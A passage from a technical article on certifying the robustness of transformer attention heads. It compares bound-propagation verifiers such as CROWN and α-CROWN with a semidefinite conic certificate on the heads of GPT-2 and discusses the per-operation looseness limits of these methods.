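Liu and colleagues reported certified radii up to 3.6 times as large after optimising the planes in six-layer networks. This result is compatible with the limit.

CROWN-BaF's fixed planes usually give a final bound well above the minimum. In the running example, optimisation lowered the upper bound from 1.75 to 1.25, leaving only a gap of 0.25 that it cannot remove.

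The minimum also depends on the ranges that the verifier has derived, which in a deep network are often wider than the true ranges. Suppose loose bounds in earlier layers give $q$ and $k$ a derived range of [0.25, 1.75]. Every affine upper bound on the product is then at least $1+0.75^2=1.56$ at the centre, so the verifier cannot prove that the product stays below 1.5. If better planes in those layers narrow the ranges to the true [0.5, 1.5], the minimum falls to 1.25 and the verifier can prove the claim. Such improvements can build up from layer to layer, but they stop once the ranges are exact.

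The theorem covers functions whose value and slope are both zero at the original input, but a network's margin usually has a nonzero slope there. For $qk-d$, the linear term moves the worst input to $d=-0.5$, where CROWN-BaF's plane matches the function. The plane therefore gives the exact maximum of 1.25, although it is still 0.25 too high at $d=0$. This is why choosing good slopes matters, even though it can't lower the plane at the original input.

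The functions the theorem covers arise when a verifier replaces part of a network with its linear approximation and must bound the remainder, the difference between the two. For several consecutive layers, the limit holds with the multipliers that back-substitution gives each operation. These multipliers depend on the slopes in later layers, but if those slopes approach the true derivatives as the perturbation shrinks, the multipliers approach fixed values. The leading term of the limit then no longer depends on the verifier's choices.

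### Methods outside the limit

The theorem applies to affine bounds that hold on the whole box of an operation's input ranges. DeepT-Precise isn't subject to it, which is why it could bound the running example's product by exactly 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps every query-key product as a polynomial in the perturbation, so terms can also cancel in later steps. Branch-and-bound gets below 1.25 by splitting the box, which gives each part its own centre and narrower ranges.

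ReLU networks have a similar history, in which a barrier turned out to limit one family of methods rather than verification in general. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best results that a large class of linear relaxations can achieve. These results did not significantly narrow the gap between existing verifiers and attacks. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) then presented a tighter relaxation of individual neurons outside that class, with a fast algorithm that surpassed the strongest possible algorithm within the class.

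*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addressed the loss on Euclidean balls. Standard verifiers choose lines that are valid on the whole box around the ball, including the box's distant corners. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but computes a new constant term for a whole layer of ReLUs together, so the bound only has to hold on the ball. This adds one parameter per layer. On an image classifier with 65,000 neurons, it verified 63.5 per cent of the images, compared with 2.5 per cent for α-CROWN. The formula is specific to ReLUs, so products in attention would need a new one.

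### One relaxation for a whole head

Ataei's own verifier bounds all of a head's operations together. It uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation in which the unknowns form a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues.

The running example shows how this helps. The product is $1-d^2$, which isn't linear in $d$. The relaxation introduces a new variable $D$ to stand for $d^2$, so the product becomes the linear expression $1-D$. It can't require $D=d^2$, because that condition isn't convex. Instead it requires

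$$\begin{pmatrix}1&d\\ d&D\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad D\le 0.25 .$$

The matrix condition means $D\ge d^2$, so $D$ can't be negative and $1-D$ can't exceed 1. The relaxation gives the exact range, [0.75, 1].

For a real head, the matrix contains all pairwise products of the perturbations and attention weights. Some entries represent the product of a word's attention weight and the same word's perturbation. These entries let the relaxation capture that a change may both raise a word's score and lower its value, which ranges alone can't express.

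Each softmax attention weight is $a_j=e^{t_j}$, where $t_j$ is the word's score minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The condition $a_j\ge e^{t_j}$ is convex, and solvers can handle it exactly as an exponential cone constraint. The opposite condition isn't convex, so the relaxation uses the chord of the exponential as an upper limit. It also requires the weights to add up to 1. If $t_j$ varies over a range of width $w$, the chord exceeds the exponential by at most $w^2/8$ times the largest possible weight. For $w=0.5$ this is about 3 per cent of that weight.

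Ataei proves that the whole certificate has second-order accuracy, meaning its error shrinks at least in proportion to the square of the perturbation radius. Halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter but only halves the range over which the output can move, so the error also shrinks relative to that range. But a first-order bound keeps overestimating by a fixed share of the range, however small the perturbation. The proof also gives a formula for the largest possible error, which a user can evaluate before running the solver.

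The chord's slack matters only for words whose values exceed the head's output. Extra attention on a word with a lower value would pull the average down, so it can't raise the bound. On GPT-2, slack weighted this way had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the measured error, compared with 0.76 for unweighted slack.

Solving the relaxation takes far longer than bound propagation. The table gives the median solve times on GPT-2 small with four processor threads. Positions are numbered from zero, so position 4 is the fifth token.

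| Query position | Tokens read | Dimension of the lifted vector | Median solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 965 | 22 s |
| 8 | 9 | 1,737 | 115 s |
| 12 | 13 | 2,509 | 382 s |

Solving time grows roughly with the cube of the dimension, which matches the cubic complexity that Chiu and colleagues give for semidefinite verifiers. If this growth continued, one head reading 100 tokens would take about two days. Solving all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn would take about 53 minutes at position 4 and 15 hours at position 12, for one direction of the output. Ataei describes a sparser version that has the same error bound and whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but the preprint doesn't measure how tight this version is in practice.

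These solvers return approximate answers, which can also make the bounds unsound. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run on small artificial heads, the solver's result was below an output that some input attained. Ataei therefore computes a corrected bound from the solver's output that is valid even if the solver stopped early, and adds an allowance for rounding errors in this calculation. Ataei describes the allowance as generous but acknowledges that it falls short of a rigorous proof.

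### Results on the heads of GPT-2

The main comparison covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short English sentences, at query position 4. Each token vector that the head reads can move within a Euclidean ball whose radius is a fixed percentage of the vector's length. The output direction is the direction of the head's original output. CROWN and α-CROWN come from the auto_LiRPA library, which uses the convex softmax bounds that Wei and colleagues published in 2023.

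Ataei measures each error against the exact worst case when the query is fixed. When the query varies, no exact value is available, so Ataei uses the worst input found by a search from many starting points. The table shows the median amount by which each upper bound exceeds these values, as a percentage of the output's range.

| Query | Radius | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
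| Fixed | 0.2% | 570 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| Fixed | 1% | 1,120 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Fixed | 2% | 1,680 | 25.5 | 19.9 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 720 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Varying | 0.5% | 1,530 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 1% | 1,920 | 217 | 172 | 9.8 |

The conic certificate is tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The advantage is largest when the query varies, so that both factors of each query-key product change. At a radius of 1 per cent, CROWN's excess is more than twice the maximum distance the output can move, while the conic certificate's excess is about a tenth of that distance.

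In these tests, CROWN's error also shrinks roughly with the square of the radius, or slightly faster, so its disadvantage is a larger constant factor, not a worse rate. It takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and is more than a thousand times faster than the conic certificate with a varying query.

More optimisation hardly changes α-CROWN's result. On one of the sentences, Ataei ran it for 20 to 500 steps at two step sizes, and the median ratio of its error to the conic certificate's changed by less than 0.1 per cent. We would expect this if tuning can't remove most of the remaining error. The experiment adjusts all the available parameters together, so it doesn't show how much the product planes contribute.

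The conic certificate also loosens as the radius grows. When the test also includes positions 8 and 12, the certificate's median excess is 13.5 per cent at a radius of 1 per cent and 21 per cent at 2 per cent. Branch-and-bound on the scores can tighten the certificate. At position 4 and a radius of 1 per cent, using 24 solves per head cut the median distance between the certificate and the worst input found from 8.7 to 2.0 per cent of the range.

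### A direct test on whole blocks

The comparison above doesn't test the per-operation limit directly, because a single head's output has a linear part. Ataei therefore ran a separate experiment on remainders, perturbing one token at the input of a GPT-2 block and following the effect through that block's attention, feed-forward part and normalisations to a head in the next block. Subtracting the linear approximation leaves a function whose value and slope are zero at the original input, as the theorem requires.

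Across 132 cases, the theory predicts that a per-operation bound on this function is loose by a median factor of 140, with a range from 33 to 722. The effective rank accounts for a factor of about 11. The rest comes from terms of opposite sign that can't cancel and from products whose two factors don't reach their extremes together.

At radii up to 0.1 per cent of the token's length, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted per-operation sum, and its looseness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the prediction. The bound is therefore more than a hundred times too loose in a typical case, and the per-operation excess accounts for most of that looseness.

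The experiment also shows that layer normalisation, despite its factor of 767, isn't the main source of looseness at these small radii. The activation function in the feed-forward part and the products of attention weights and values account for 79 to 92 per cent of the per-operation sum. All other operations, including layer normalisation, make up the rest. Layer normalisation could matter more at larger radii or in networks with other weights.

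### From one head to a network

The conic certificate bounds one head at a time, for perturbations of the normalised tokens that the head takes as input. It therefore does not prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every permitted input, and its numbers can't be compared with the certified radii of DeepT or CROWN-BaF.

The balls around normalised tokens also only approximate what happens inside a network. Normalisation gives every vector nearly the same length before the learned scale and shift, so it can't produce most of the points in such a ball. The balls let every token vary independently, whereas in a real network changing one word affects all the tokens in later layers in a coordinated way. Even a tight bound over these balls can therefore overestimate how much a change to the network's input could affect the head.

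The preprint is recent and has a single author, and its GPT-2 comparison uses five sentences and heads that read only five tokens. The argument about opposite corners takes a few lines that anyone can check, and the reduction from maximum cut is also short, but the experimental figures depend on code that Ataei has made public, together with the exact worst cases for a fixed query. Nobody has yet compared the per-operation limit with the optimised planes on the multi-layer classifiers of Huang and colleagues or Liu and colleagues. Such a comparison would show how much of the remaining looseness better slopes could remove.

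Certifying a deep network this way would require tight bounds on the remainders of whole blocks, which Ataei leaves to future work. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports results for all of GPT-2 small, using a linear approximation of the stack of blocks. It uses closed-form bounds for the first layer's attention, but for deeper layers it estimates the remainder from samples. In its end-to-end tests on GPT-2, it doubles this estimate as a safety margin. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests. The paper describes all its certificates as sound and gives a closed-form bound as a fallback, but a result that uses the sampled estimate isn't a proof, because samples can miss the largest remainder.
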